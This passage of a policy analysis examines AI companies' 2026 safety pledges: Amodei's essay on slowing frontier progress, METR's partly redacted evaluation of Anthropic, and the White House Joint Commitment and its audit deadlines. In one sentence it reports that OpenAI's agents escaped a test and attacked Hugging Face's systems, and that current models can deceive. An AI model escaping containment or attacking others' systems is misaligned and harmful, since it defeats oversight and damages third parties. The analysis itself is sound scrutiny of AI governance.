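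In the same week that it removed the pause, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the market rewards a visible refusal but not restraint in training, which hardly anyone notices. It notes that Anthropic's value rose above $900 billion while SaferAI's low rating was public. This is suggestive, but investors had many other reasons to value a company whose revenue was growing so quickly, and the low rating may have hurt the company in ways nobody could see.

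### Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow down the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that summer OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

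1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not argue that this would spread AI faster. He accepted slower progress for the sake of safety, so the essay is partly free of the rhetoric that the checks are meant to catch. He also gave a reason for his change of mind that others can examine. He wrote that AI models in 2023 were too weak for a pause to teach researchers much, but that current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely, but he gave no threshold in that passage.

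Anthropic took the first step alone. By October it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised that METR would publish its risk assessments. The update also set out requirements for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR then examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the first of Amodei's two concerns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that METR could state its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

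This is much better than a seal like TRUSTe's. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. But readers still cannot check the reasoning, and Anthropic chooses which outsiders get inside access. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that, at about the time of the essay, Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

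How much Anthropic gives up is harder to judge. Evaluators cost money and can embarrass a company, but Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its competitors. However, most of the slowdown depends on the other two steps, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Its limits on military use are one public example, but outsiders cannot add up the rest.

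Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the warning about a commercial race but points out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to go public. A slower race could suit the leader and also large developers generally, because each could spend less on training without falling behind. Companies that agree to compete less usually risk breaking competition law, and Amodei admitted that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Seeking that support would fit Stigler's account of industries that use the state to limit competition.

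But a slowdown also gives weaker companies time to catch up, so it does not obviously favour Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all welcomed the proposal, which they probably would not have done if it only raised their costs. Their support is equally consistent with sincere concern about safety and with wanting to spend less on the race. If Anthropic kept up a slowdown while a competitor overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

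### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, independent audits and review by a committee of the board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump still opposed a federal law. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

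Two weeks earlier, Huang had rejected new laws. After signing, he said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Nvidia gave up little by making the promise, since its main business is selling chips. A voluntary scheme can also help an industry avoid a compulsory one, as TRUSTe's founding members hoped theirs would. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society told reporters that only legal liability and regulation would reduce the danger, because the harm from unsafe decisions falls on the public. Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

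The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. These dates improve on September's promises because outsiders can see whether a company misses one.

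The schedule does little to meet the check for verification, though. The companies pay the auditors, who have no deadline for finishing. The schedule specifies no result that would stop a release, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. A company could hire an auditor on time, never let it publish a finding, and still meet every deadline, leaving its customers knowing no more than they do now.
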